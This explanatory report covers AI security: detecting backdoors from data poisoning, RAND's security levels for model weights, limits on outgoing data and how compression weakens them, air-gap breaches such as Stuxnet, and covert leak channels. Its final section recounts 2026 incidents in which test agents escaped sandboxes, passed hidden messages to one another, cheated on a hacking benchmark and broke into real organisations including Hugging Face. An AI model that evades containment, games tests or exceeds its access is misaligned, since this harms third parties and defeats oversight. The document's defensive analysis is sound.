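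Governments have focused on records and checks. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) announced joint guidance from American security agencies and their foreign partners. The guidance recommends hash checks and regular re-scraping by dataset maintainers, according to BABL AI's *NSA, CISA, and Allies Release Joint Guidance on Securing Data for AI*. The law firm Alston & Bird (2025) adds digital signatures and checks on the origin of outside data. These measures make it much harder to tamper with a dataset after it is finished. But a signature only shows who supplied the file, so if Common Crawl signed a snapshot that already contained poisoned pages, the signature would still be valid.

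### Looking for a backdoor in the finished model

If poisoned text may have got through, a developer can examine the trained model. For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) used fine-tuning to put backdoors in about 800 models with 1 to 70 billion weights. They assumed that the examiner has the weights and knows what kind of bad behaviour to look for, but doesn't have the training data or the trigger.

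Three methods that search automatically for the trigger never found it. They found other strings that made the model misbehave, but most models have such strings. A cruder method tried about 24,000 candidates and ranked them by how often they set off the behaviour. This put the real trigger at the top wherever the backdoor worked well, but the researchers had included the trigger among the candidates. An examiner who didn't know the trigger could list single words, but not every possible phrase. Hughes and colleagues conclude that no method reliably finds every backdoor. They also noticed that some poisoned models were unusually easy to manipulate in general, which an examiner could at least take as a sign that something is wrong.

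Another scanner, Trigger in the Haystack, lets the model write freely and searches the output for memorised pieces of the poison. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried this approach on a backdoor with a diffuse trigger, an obsessive way of writing about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 samples was related to it.

Looking inside the model works better when the trigger is already known. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with a harmless language-switching backdoor and found patterns of internal activity that separated prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. Some of those patterns only detected the trigger, and switching them off didn't necessarily stop the language switching.

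Since no one can certify that the corpus or the model is clean, Hu and colleagues recommend checking what an agent is about to do, whatever prompted it. Software can block risky commands or ask a person to approve them, and the agent can work in a sandbox with few permissions. Isolation helps more when the agent is running than it did during training, because a harmful command can do little damage on a machine that holds nothing valuable and isn't connected to anything else.

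## RAND's security levels and the case for disconnecting model weights

An air gap offers little protection against text planted in the training data but much more against data leaving the cluster, and the model weights are the most valuable data that could leave.

RAND (2024), an American research institute, cites estimates of $78 million to train GPT-4 and nearly $200 million to train Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who copies the weights pays none of this. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). The thief can fine-tune the model to remove its refusals, and the developer cannot monitor its use or get it back. According to RAND, at least one and arguably two of the most capable models of their time had leaked irreversibly by 2024.

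RAND's report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Sella Nevo and five colleagues, supplied much of the vocabulary that people now use for this problem. It covers only weights, partly because they are easier to protect than a developer's other secrets. Many engineers need to know a model's design and can remember it, but nobody can memorise terabytes of numbers, and most staff need only the model's answers.

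### Attackers and routes

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 from leading AI companies and 6 national security officials. It sorted attackers into five classes by their resources and defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each level should stop one class of attacker and all weaker ones.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Encryption, guarded cloud data centres, multifactor login |
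| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, security tests by outsiders |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, corporate spies, disgruntled employees | Few people with direct access, two approvals for sensitive changes |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading intelligence agencies | Physically separate machines, a hardware limit on outgoing data |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, armed guards |

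RAND describes SL5, its highest level, more cautiously than the others. It says a system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" thwart its class of attackers, but for SL5 it says only that somebody could "plausibly" claim the system thwarts most of them.

RAND also listed 38 routes by which somebody could reach the weights, in nine groups. Attackers have already used the great majority of them against real organisations. RAND doesn't rate air gaps against each group, so the last column here is only a rough guide:

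| Group | Routes | Example | What an air gap does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Attacking software that nobody has updated | Blocks attacks from a distance |
| Misusing credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee out of a password | Makes the password useless from outside |
| Undermining access controls | 4 | A flaw in the encryption | Blocks attacks from a distance |
| Going around the main defences | 3 | A second, less secure copy of the file | Nothing, if that copy is online |
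| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | Training an imitation on the model's answers | Nothing, while customers can use the model |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Picking up a computer's radio emissions | Little |
| Physical access | 7 | Armed break-in | Nothing |
| Suppliers | 3 | Tampering with equipment before delivery | Makes it harder to send data out |
| People | 5 | Bribery or extortion | Makes it harder to send data out |

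An air gap therefore mainly protects against the 12 routes in the top three rows. Blocking these is valuable because an attacker can use them from another country at little risk. But RAND warns that spending more on one group of routes doesn't make up for a weakness in another, and it lists breaching an air-gapped network as a separate route.

The experts also scored, from 1 to 5, how feasible each attack route is for each class of attacker. They judged that eight routes were probably out of reach for the three weaker classes but not for states. These scores are opinions, and the experts agreed much less about states than about criminals. Several national security experts told RAND that most of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public, so a company that plans only for attacks it has read about will underestimate the threat.

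### Where isolation enters

An isolated network first appears at SL3, as one of several ways for staff to work with the weights. RAND would let up to 50 people into a network where they can handle the weights directly, and would let only 20 people make copies. Everyone else would use the weights only through software that returns limited outputs.

At SL4, the company keeps the weights on machines that are physically separate from its other computers. Every connection between these machines and the outside passes through simple, specialised hardware that can't run arbitrary programs and that limits the total flow of outgoing data. RAND suspected that standard cloud services couldn't meet these conditions.

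RAND requires a true air gap only at SL5. The isolated network would hold the training cluster and at least the research that needs direct access to the weights. Several people must approve anything that leaves, and no more than 50 gigabytes may leave in a month, including data on paper and drives.

Even SL5 doesn't require the model that customers use to be offline. RAND proposes keeping that model's weights in sealed devices modelled on hardware security modules, the tamper-resistant boxes in which banks and others keep their most sensitive encryption keys. The weights would never leave the device, but users could send it questions and receive answers, and perhaps fine-tune the model within strict limits. RAND knew of no such device for AI, and many questions about how to build one remained open.

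SL5's other requirements are at least as demanding. Nobody may work on the system alone. The company writes its own software or gets it from an extremely reliable source, and buys all its hardware from vetted suppliers. Staff inspect every device in the isolated network about once a week for drill holes and swapped cables. Executives have bodyguards. If a fault shuts the system down, engineers may not plug in an outside device to find out why. The company also maintains eight independent layers of defence, each of which should hold if all the others fail.

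In 2024, RAND considered SL5 "currently not possible". It didn't say when that would change, but thought some of the work could take years and would probably need help from national security agencies. It also believed that off-the-shelf products could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. Some of its experts thought SL3 would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system would seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

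### A draft standard for level five

The most detailed later plan comes from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025. It published the first draft of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) in March 2026, after workshops with security staff from AI companies and government specialists. The standard is meant to enable developers to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. It is designed for defense against an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to a billion dollars.

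Their design has two layers. The outer layer is an air-gapped network for research and training, which may extend over encrypted lines to other data centres and an office in San Francisco. It connects to no other network, but its cables cross ground that the company doesn't control, so its air gap is weaker than that of a single locked room. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether anyone can secure such long lines against a state.

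That network contains "weight enclaves", which hold the most capable models and run only approved code. Each enclave sits in one building, and hardware limits how much data can leave it. Anything over the limit has to be carried to another enclave on an encrypted drive. This is a serious problem for companies that spread one training run over several sites, because the sites normally exchange large updates far more often than a courier could deliver them. Thiergart and colleagues accept that such training may be infeasible under this rule.

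The draft also requires both software and people to check incoming data for planted text. At 250 words a minute, one person would need about 34,000 years to read the Dolma 3 mix without stopping, so people could check only samples and whatever the software flags. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the best available detection isn't good enough against a sophisticated attacker.

The American government has begun to take part. Guo and Tomlinson (2026) published the draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis* in July for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes many of the security standards that federal agencies follow. The law firm Wiley's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) describes the draft as an analysis of threats and gaps with basic recommendations. The agenda for a NIST workshop that month (NIST, 2026) lists talks on the SL5 draft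 and on a RAND standard for SL3. In IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo has since called for a national sprint to reach the top level.

### What developers meet in 2026

Thiergart estimated in *Security*, a May 2025 conference talk, that most leading AI companies were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, with some well below that. *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026) puts them at roughly SL3. Both estimates are informal, and companies have good reasons not to publish their weaknesses.

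Anthropic's description of its defences fits these estimates. When it launched Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it adopted a security standard called ASL-3, which covers criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and untargeted attacks by states. The standard excluded states that target the company specifically and employees who can get access to the systems that process the weights. ASL-3 therefore required less protection against employees than RAND's SL3. Anthropic's 2026 policy does require protection against insiders, and its recommendations to the industry refer to SL4, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

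Anthropic's plans for isolation changed during 2026. In February, it listed a "mock secure research environment" as a possible project, a very small simulation of how its engineers would work on isolated networks (Anthropic, *Previous goals*, 2026). In May, it postponed the first phase from that month to the end of September and wrote that early discussions had left it "skeptical that isolated networks are a feasible path forward" within one to two years. By October 19, it had built a prototype. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) reports that the company used the prototype mostly to test how much productivity its staff would lose, and put little work into the accompanying physical security. It plans to run some finished models in isolated environments "in the near future", a much smaller step than moving its training behind an air gap.

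SL5 may become available a year or more after the models that most need it. Thiergart and colleagues designed it mainly for a company that is close to automating AI research, and they expect it to be available in 2028 or 2029. Anthropic considers it plausible that its systems could automate AI research as early as 2027.

### Limiting what can leave

A company can keep its machines connected to a network and still get some of the benefit of an air gap by limiting how much data can leave them. *Activating ASL3 Protections*, a 2025 Anthropic announcement, describes preliminary limits of this kind around the machines that hold the company's model weights.

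The limit works because the weights are so much larger than anything else that has to leave. The time a thief needs is

time = size / rate.

Over a fast data-centre connection of 10 gigabits per second, two terabytes of weights would leave in 27 minutes. Slower connections change the picture:

| Outgoing rate | Full 2 terabytes | Compressed 4 times | Compressed 16 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 megabyte per second | 23 days | 6 days | 1.4 days |
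| 10 kilobytes per second | 6.3 years | 1.6 years | 4.8 months |

The longer the theft takes, the more likely the company is to notice. If the company has a 1% chance of detecting the theft each day, a thief who needs 23 days succeeds 79% of the time. One who needs 4.8 months succeeds 23% of the time, and one who needs 6.3 years has almost no chance.

This defence limits theft no matter how the thief got in. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than that. Anthropic also found that setting the limits forced it to work out what data was leaving its systems and why, which helped it detect intrusions.

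Compression is the main weakness. Developers commonly shrink models two to four times to run them more cheaply, but they need the smaller version to work immediately. A thief can shrink the weights much further and repair the damage later with extra training. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, estimate that this could make the file 16 to 100 times smaller with little loss, cutting the time for a theft from months to days. They retrained and scored compressed models only up to 7 billion weights. For a 70-billion-weight model, they measured only how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, and the match was close enough to suggest that very strong compression might work. If a thief can make the file 100 times smaller, the 6.3 years in the table become 23 days, and a limit based on the full file size protects the company much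 less than it expects.

RAND suggested limiting the data that can leave an SL4 installation in a year to about 5% of the size of the weights. For two terabytes of weights, that is 100 gigabytes a year, or 3.2 kilobytes per second, which is about 700 tokens per second of uncompressed text. If a chatbot writes 50 tokens per second for each user, the installation can serve 14 people at once.

RAND would allow many such installations, each with its own copy of the weights and its own limit. That helps customers, but a thief who got into 20 of them could take a different twentieth of the file from each and have all of it within a year. RAND's experts argued about this measure more heatedly than about most. Some thought it extremely useful and nearly free, while others thought it ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use.

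SL5 allows 50 gigabytes a month, or 600 gigabytes a year, which is six times what SL4 would allow for the same model. But SL5 keeps the SL4 limit on network connections, and the 50 gigabytes also cover drives and documents that several people have approved. No drive may hold more than a hundredth of the weights.

Developers can make room for customers by sending less data out of the enclave. Text compresses well, so a company can compress its model's answers before sending them. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* proposes going further by having a weaker model outside question a strong model inside, which replies with only a few bits. The weaker model then writes the full text. This is close to Yampolskiy's idea of an AI that answers only yes or no, except that another AI asks the questions. Thiergart and colleagues suggest keeping a model's intermediate reasoning inside the enclave and sending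 out only the conclusions.

No usable limit on outgoing data would protect small secrets. A new training method, for example, may take up only a few lines of code, as Thiergart pointed out in her talk.

### What a full gap costs

A full air gap slows research. Engineers look up documentation, download software components and increasingly work with AI tools that run on someone else's computers. With an air gap, the company has to bring each of these inside or do without it. Staff can't work from home or bring in a phone. Nobody has published a good measurement of how much this slows AI research, and Anthropic's October update includes no figure from its prototype.

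Software fixes reach a disconnected cluster late because staff have to carry each one in. Yet RAND calls for critical security updates to be installed on production systems within seven days at SL3, and SL5 includes every SL3 rule. A delay does less harm when outsiders can't reach the cluster.

Many people say they need access to the weights. Some of RAND's experts insisted that a company can't secure its weights unless it limits access to a few dozen people at most, while others thought this unnecessary or impossible. Background checks add to the difficulty. Thiergart said in 2025 that many of the best engineers at American AI companies are not American citizens, and that government clearances take too long for the industry. She also thought few of the engineers would move to the desert to live beside a data centre.

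The largest cost of disconnecting the weights is lost revenue, because most of a model's earnings depend on customers being able to reach it. RAND proposed solving this with the sealed device, which nobody had built. Thiergart listed as an open question whether a company at SL5 could serve customers at all.

### Whether the costs are worth paying

One reason to disconnect model weights is that a developer can't undo their theft the way it can change a stolen password. An air gap also blocks remote attacks through undiscovered flaws, while a company that relies on fixing flaws is always behind an attacker who finds them first. Because buildings and secure processors take years to design, a company that waits until it is sure it needs them will be too late. Starting early also lets engineers solve the daily inconveniences one at a time, instead of losing remote access overnight in a crisis.

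Companies may also give up less by isolating their models in the future. Thiergart and colleagues expect that as companies approach automated AI research, the value of their best models will come more from research inside the company than from serving customers. They mention this to explain why states would want to steal such models, but a developer also gives up much less by keeping a model offline if no one else uses it. In the meantime, though, the company still has to pay for its computers, largely with money from customers.

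Competition is the objection that worries companies most. If one company isolates its research and the others don't, it bears the burden alone and may fall behind a rival with weaker security. A common standard would help, but only if foreign competitors accepted it or were too far behind to matter.

A stolen model also loses its value quickly when rivals are close behind, and even faster if they release their own weights. Thiergart answers that sabotage would still matter. If two countries are about to automate AI research, each has a strong reason to damage the other's training runs, and losing a few weeks might be decisive. That is a good reason to protect training, but a weaker argument for an air gap than theft is, because a saboteur only has to get something small in, and staff carry software and data into isolated networks all the time. Stuxnet got through this way.

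Disconnecting the training cluster also does not protect the copies that serve customers, and a thief will choose the least protected copy. For a model on public sale, strict limits on every machine that holds the weights probably improve security more than an air gap around the training cluster. The air gap is most useful for a model that the company keeps to itself, and in the months between the end of training and release. It would also stop such a model from acting on outside systems, which is why OpenAI and Anthropic restricted live internet access in 2026.

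### A finished model on a classified network

Some AI models already run behind air gaps. In January 2025, OpenAI agreed to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, for scientists at the American nuclear weapons laboratories. Venado then moved to a classified network.

Such an installation mainly protects the customer's secrets. *Securing Intelligence* (Viggh and Tsagaratos, 2026), a report from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, recommends isolated models for defence, research laboratories and critical infrastructure, because a company that runs a model in the cloud can see everything its users type. The report cites Samsung, whose confidential source code leaked through ChatGPT. A laboratory that designs warheads could hardly use a model if an outside company could see what its staff typed.

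Running a finished model on a laboratory's isolated network is also far easier than isolating a training cluster. Somebody can carry the finished weights in once. The laboratory needs no deliveries of web text and only a small fraction of the processors that training takes. It already has guards, cleared staff and a separate network, and its scientists are used to leaving their phones outside. The model's users work on site, so its answers don't have to leave.

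Isolation has drawbacks here too. The model's knowledge gets older until somebody brings in a new version, and the model can't search the web to fill the gaps. OpenAI can't monitor for misuse from outside, as it does with its online customers, so the laboratory has to. Each installation also puts another copy of the weights in a building that foreign intelligence services already had good reason to get into.

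## Stuxnet and other breaches of disconnected networks

Armies and nuclear plants relied on air gaps long before AI companies considered them, and intruders have crossed some of those gaps. The most thoroughly studied case is Stuxnet, a worm (a program that copies itself from computer to computer) aimed at the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran, whose control systems had no internet connection.

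### What Stuxnet did

Natanz enriches uranium in thousands of centrifuges, whose rotors spin at up to 63,000 revolutions per minute and break easily. Stuxnet took over the industrial controllers that run the centrifuges. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) describes two versions. The older one shut valves to raise the gas pressure while showing the control room a recording of normal readings. It was apparently active by late 2007, according to *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (Institute for Science and International Security, 2013). The newer one, from 2009, set the rotor speed to as high as 84,600 revolutions per minute for 15 minutes. About a month later, it slowed the rotors almost to a stop and then sped them up again.

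Langner argues that the attackers could have destroyed hundreds of centrifuges at once but preferred to wear them out, so that Iran's engineers would blame their own equipment. The centrifuges were an old, unreliable design, and up to 10% of them failed every year without any sabotage, so the extra failures were less likely to raise suspicion.

The evidence that Natanz was the target comes from Stuxnet's code. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, point out that the code returns the motors to 1,064 hertz, exactly the figure an official had given their institute for Iran's centrifuges in 2008. They could not confirm that Natanz used the motor controls Stuxnet searched for, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects the plant, didn't know either. If Natanz was the target, as almost everyone now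 believes, the attackers knew more about its equipment than the inspectors did.

### How it got in, and who sent it

Someone carried Stuxnet into the plant's disconnected network. Langner thinks the attackers infected the computers of contractors, who had weaker security than the plant but regularly brought laptops and USB drives into it. Albright and colleagues suggest that plant staff may have unknowingly brought it in on a removable drive. The older version of Stuxnet could reach a computer only if someone installed it there or opened an infected file. The newer version also copied itself across local networks and onto removable drives, perhaps because the attackers had lost their direct access to the plant.

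Stuxnet was discovered because it copied itself so widely. The worm reached roughly 100,000 computers, most of them in Iran, and in June 2010 a little-known Belarusian antivirus company, VirusBlokAda, came across it. Someone had submitted a sample of an older version to a public scanning service in 2007, but no antivirus company understood what it was.

Langner thinks Stuxnet spread beyond Natanz when contractors carried it to their other clients. He rejects the popular story that a programming error let it escape when an engineer connected a laptop to an infected controller, because the controllers held only the sabotage code, which could not infect a laptop.

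Much less is certain about who was responsible. In 2012, *The New York Times* reported that Stuxnet was part of an American and Israeli operation called Olympic Games. Most researchers accept this, but neither government has openly admitted it. If a Dutch engineer brought infected equipment into the plant for Dutch intelligence, as has been alleged, then at least one carrier acted knowingly.

### How many centrifuges broke

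Stuxnet is usually said to have destroyed 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz, a figure Albright and colleagues inferred from the IAEA's inspection reports. The plant had 8,692 centrifuges in November 2009. By February 2010, Iran had disconnected 11 of the 18 groups of centrifuges in one part of the plant. Warrick (2011) reports in *Iran's Natanz Nuclear Facility Recovered Quickly from Stuxnet Cyberattack* that UN cameras recorded Iran removing more than 10% of about 9,000 machines over six months and then installing replacements.

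Some of those machines would have failed anyway. At 10% a year, the normal loss over six months is

9,000 × 0.10 × ½ = 450,

which leaves about 550 of the 1,000 to explain. If the failures all happened within three months, as Albright and colleagues think likely, the normal loss is about 225 and the unexplained remainder is 775.

Stuxnet is a plausible cause of the rest of the centrifuge failures, but nobody outside Iran has proved it. A batch of badly made parts could also have caused them, although Albright and colleagues doubt that such parts would have lasted as long as these did. Langner notes that nobody has published how many controllers Stuxnet infected. In November 2010, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation said that staff had caught the virus before it did any harm, but six days later President Ahmadinejad admitted problems with "a limited number of our centrifuges".

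The effect on Iran's nuclear programme is even less clear. Production of enriched uranium rose during the months when the centrifuges were failing, and by mid-2010 Iran had about 5,000 spare machines. Langner estimates that Stuxnet set the programme back by two years, but this depends on a guess about how much Iran would otherwise have produced.

### The Pentagon's classified networks

Crossing an air gap can take far less skill than Stuxnet did. In 2008, someone put an infected flash drive into an American military laptop at a base in the Middle East. A worm on the drive spread through both unclassified and classified networks. William Lynn, then deputy defense secretary, made the incident public in *Defending a New Domain* (2010). He blamed a foreign intelligence agency and warned that the worm could have sent data to servers abroad, but he did not say that it had.

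Lynn said the military "did not think our classified networks could be penetrated", according to the Center for Homeland Defense and Security. The worm reached the classified network on the drives that people routinely used to move data from the unclassified one. Lynn accepted that the worm was not the most capable threat, according to Route Fifty's *The cyberattack that awakened the Pentagon* (2010).

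Removing the malware behind the 2008 Pentagon infection took nearly 14 months and helped lead to the creation of US Cyber Command. Brookings' *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack* also describes disagreement within the military about whether spies had planted it. The infection and the effort to remove it are well established, but the attacker's identity isn't.

### Seventeen sets of tools and one route

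The security company ESET (2021) reviewed every publicly known set of malware built to cross air gaps and counted 17, including Stuxnet and the Pentagon worm. All 17 used USB drives, ran on Windows and spied in some way. Stuxnet was unusual in also carrying out sabotage. The oldest sample dates from 2005, according to SecurityWeek, though researchers didn't describe it publicly until 2014.

Most of these tools start by infecting an ordinary online computer. When someone plugs in a drive, the malware copies itself onto it and reaches the isolated network when that person carries the drive there. Stolen files come back the same way. About half of the tools can only carry data out of the isolated network, so the attackers can't send new instructions after the malware has arrived. A few don't involve an online computer and seem to depend on an accomplice inside.

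Attackers are still building tools of this kind. In December 2025, the security company Zscaler found a new set, which it attributes to APT37, a group backed by North Korea. *APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks* (Park, 2026) reports that the tools use removable drives to pass commands and data between online and isolated computers, but it doesn't name any isolated network that the group breached.

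Members of Japan's Ground Self-Defense Force used infected USB drives on a closed network for nearly a year, until February 2025, when a soldier complained that his computer was slow. Investigators found malware on six of eight drives, which people had plugged into more than 50 computers. Nearly half of those computers handled classified data, according to Newsweek's *Fake USB Sticks Spread China-Linked Virus in Japan’s Army* (2026), which cites Nikkei. According to Taiwan's Central News Agency, Japan's defence minister said that the army had skipped required security checks but that the malware had no substantive effect on the system.

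The early reports said that the army had received the drives during earthquake relief work in 2024, but in September 2026 the army announced that one of its members had brought them in (三村, 2026, *陸自、マルウェア感染USBは隊員の持ち込みと判明*). The army couldn't establish where that person got them. Analysts had previously linked the malware to a Chinese hacking group, but that doesn't show that the group, or anyone else, was targeting this network.

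### Leaks by sound, light, heat and radio

Researchers have also shown that an isolated computer can send data without a drive or a cable. Software can encode data in a machine's sound, indicator lights, temperature, or the radio noise from its circuits, and a nearby receiver can decode it. Mordechai Guri's group at Ben-Gurion University in Israel has demonstrated many such methods. *SPECTER Attack Uses USB Power Signals to Leak Data From Air-Gapped PCs* (Ahmed, 2026) describes SPECTER, an October 2026 demonstration in which an infected computer leaks data by changing the power it supplies through its USB ports, which affects how a phone charges.

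Rates vary enormously with the equipment and the surroundings. As rough orders of magnitude, the faster demonstrations compare like this:

| Signal | Rate | Range | Time to send a 256-bit encryption key | Time to send 2 terabytes of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 10 bits per hour | Under a metre | About a day | 180 million years |
| Sound | 100 bits per second | Several metres | 3 seconds | 5,000 years |
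| Radio | 1,000 bits per second | Several metres | Under a second | 500 years |
| Light | 5,000 bits per second | Tens of metres, with a clear view | Under a second | 100 years |

These methods are therefore a much greater threat to passwords and keys than to model weights. Even if a thief compressed the weights a hundredfold, sending them by light would take a year of continuous transmission.

Most of the methods also require malware on the isolated machine, because ordinary software doesn't encode secrets in the speed of a fan. An attacker must first get in by some other route, usually a drive, and can often bring the data out by that route too. The receiver has to be close because the signal fades with distance and disappears into background noise. (An exception is picking up the radio emissions of a screen, which needs a receiver but no malware.)

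ESET found no publicly analysed attack that used any of these signals, although such attacks have been alleged. It recommends that defenders deal with USB drives first, which is sensible for nearly everyone because all 17 known sets of tools used them.

### What the air gaps achieved

An air gap makes an attack more expensive, but Stuxnet's cost is a poor measure of how much more. Langner concludes that its makers needed a state's resources, including working centrifuges filled with real uranium gas to test it on. Most of that expense came from sabotaging an unusual plant without anyone noticing. Crossing the gap may have been fairly cheap once the attackers knew which contractors to infect.

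The gaps slowed the attackers down. Albright and colleagues estimate that Stuxnet could have taken months to spread from the first infected computer to the controllers. An intruder on a connected network can try something, see the result and try again within seconds, but one who relies on drives must wait for somebody to carry each message. Stuxnet's makers couldn't call it off, because it had no function for removing itself from infected controllers.

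ESET attributes all 17 sets of tools to well-resourced groups of the kind that usually work for states. This suggests that air gaps keep out most criminals, although criminals may also be less interested in such networks. The Pentagon and Japanese cases show that protection depends on people following the rules about drives. Nobody can work out how often air gaps fail, because victims rarely disclose breaches and nobody counts the attackers who gave up.

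Isolation also makes intruders harder to find. Antivirus companies discover new malware largely through reports their products send from customers' machines, and isolated machines send none. Several of the tools in ESET's review ran for years before anyone described them.

Langner thinks people who responded to Stuxnet by recommending air gaps misunderstood the attack. He is right that an air gap does little against contractors whose job requires them to cross it. But the gap at Natanz did narrow the attackers' options, because they couldn't reach the controllers over the internet and had to go through those contractors.

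### How an AI cluster differs

An enrichment plant can run for months with very little new data, while a training cluster needs a whole corpus. Stuxnet took up about half a megabyte, less than a ten-millionth of the plain text in one monthly Common Crawl release. Plain text doesn't run as a program, however, so the size of the corpus matters less than that comparison suggests. A developer can send the text in through one-way hardware, in a fixed format, and ban USB drives. This would close the route that every tool in ESET's review used, but it wouldn't stop poisoned text, which affects the model and not the computer.

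Software is the more dangerous import because it will run on the disconnected cluster. AI engineers rely on many outside components and constantly change their own programs, whereas a plant can leave its control software unchanged for years.

An AI company also has more people who want access. Suppose that each person with access has a one in a thousand chance per year of carrying in something harmful, independently of the others. With *n* people, the chance that at least one does so is

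1 − 0.999^*n*,

which is 5% for 50 people and 86% for 2,000. The one in a thousand is invented, but the comparison shows why RAND's stricter levels limit access to the weights so tightly. Contractors who replace failed processors count towards *n* as well.

Natanz is a good guide to the risk of sabotage in particular. Large training runs often suffer hardware faults and unexplained drops in performance, so engineers could easily mistake a small amount of deliberate damage for ordinary problems, as Iran's engineers apparently did.

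The largest difference is that the cluster contains a program that may try to get out. At Natanz and the Pentagon, the attackers were outside and first had to get their code running inside. A model in reinforcement learning is already running inside the cluster, and developers often let it write and run programs. It can also respond to what it finds, while Stuxnet could only follow instructions its makers had written in advance.

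A model leaking data by sound or light would not need an infected drive, but it would need an accomplice or a compromised device nearby to pick up the signal. The programs that engineers copy out and run on connected computers are a more promising route. The plant at Natanz needed to check what contractors brought in, and a company with a capable model behind an air gap also has to check what its own engineers take out. Some of those programs will be too long for anyone to read in full.

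## OpenAI and Anthropic take their models off the live internet in 2026

In the summer of 2026, two AI companies and a British government institute found that models under test had attacked real organisations and people. Some had escaped from sandboxes that were supposed to have no internet access. Others were online by mistake or because the testers had deliberately connected them. Most of these tests measured hacking skill, so the model's task was to break into a simulated computer, and the testers had switched off some of the safeguards that customers' versions have. By the end of October, Anthropic had ended live internet access in its internal tests, and OpenAI had ended it in the training of its most advanced models.

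### The Hugging Face intrusion

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, the company that made FineWeb and hosts other people's models and datasets. OpenAI published a fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on August 26.

Many of the sandboxes had no internet access and no way for one agent to contact another. But they shared an internal service that supplied software components and had a limited internet connection for downloading them. On May 12, an agent used the service to leave a note for other agents. Two weeks later, another agent used it to reach the internet.

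A team at OpenAI noticed the agents' messages and forbidden internet access in late May. The managers who handled an outage of the service in early July didn't know about the message board, so staff repaired the service and restarted the tests. By July 8, the agents were online and exchanging messages again.

Over the next few days, the models ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one, and obtained some private data and login details. They also copied private test data into a public dataset. Inside OpenAI, they gained administrator access to a research cluster. They hacked four other services as well, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

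Hugging Face publicly reported the break-in on July 16, before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible. OpenAI's staff found the agents after a security alert on July 19 and linked them to the break-in the next day. The company found no effect on its customers' data or its products. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had never planned to release.

OpenAI attributes the intrusion mainly to cheating. The agents were looking for answers to a hacking test with 898 tasks, 198 of which none of the company's models had ever solved. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A task that no model had solved was therefore

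(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved. Much of the effort was also pointless. Most of the agents already had the answer, but they had read online that the grading software also checked how a model had found it. OpenAI's version of the software made no such check.

The isolation failed at the route for bringing in software, which even an isolated cluster needs. Contractors carried software into Natanz, but a connected service delivered it at OpenAI, so the agents could make repeated attempts without waiting for anyone to carry in a drive.

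### Tests that were online by mistake

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 past test runs in which its model Claude could have got online. It found six in which Claude had broken into real systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on July 30, 2026, groups these six runs into three incidents.

All three happened in tests built by Irregular, an outside company. Claude's instructions said it was in a simulation with no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the connection was open, so Claude could get online without escaping from anything.

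Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three models involved, did the worst damage. It took login details from one company and got into a database containing several hundred rows of the company's real data. Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 real systems downloaded and ran. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its systems. The third model, an unreleased prototype, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

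A wider search in August found a fourth case, which had gone unnoticed since January, when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 got into outside systems. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts to find all four cases, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts*.

OpenAI (2026) disclosed on August 4 that its models had also been mistakenly connected to the internet during one of Irregular's tests. The fictional target had the same name as a real website, and a model attacked the real one. Anthropic's worst case began with the same kind of coincidence. Irregular found no effect beyond the website's own data, though its audit was still under way.

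### The British test

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It had also turned off the filters that normally block hacking requests. The agents' task was to attack a simulated network from inside a sandbox that kept them away from the institute's own systems. No agent tried to break out of the sandbox.

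On July 28, security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test machine. They stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions outside the scope of the test, in 10 of 122 runs. Its figures for each model work out as follows:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
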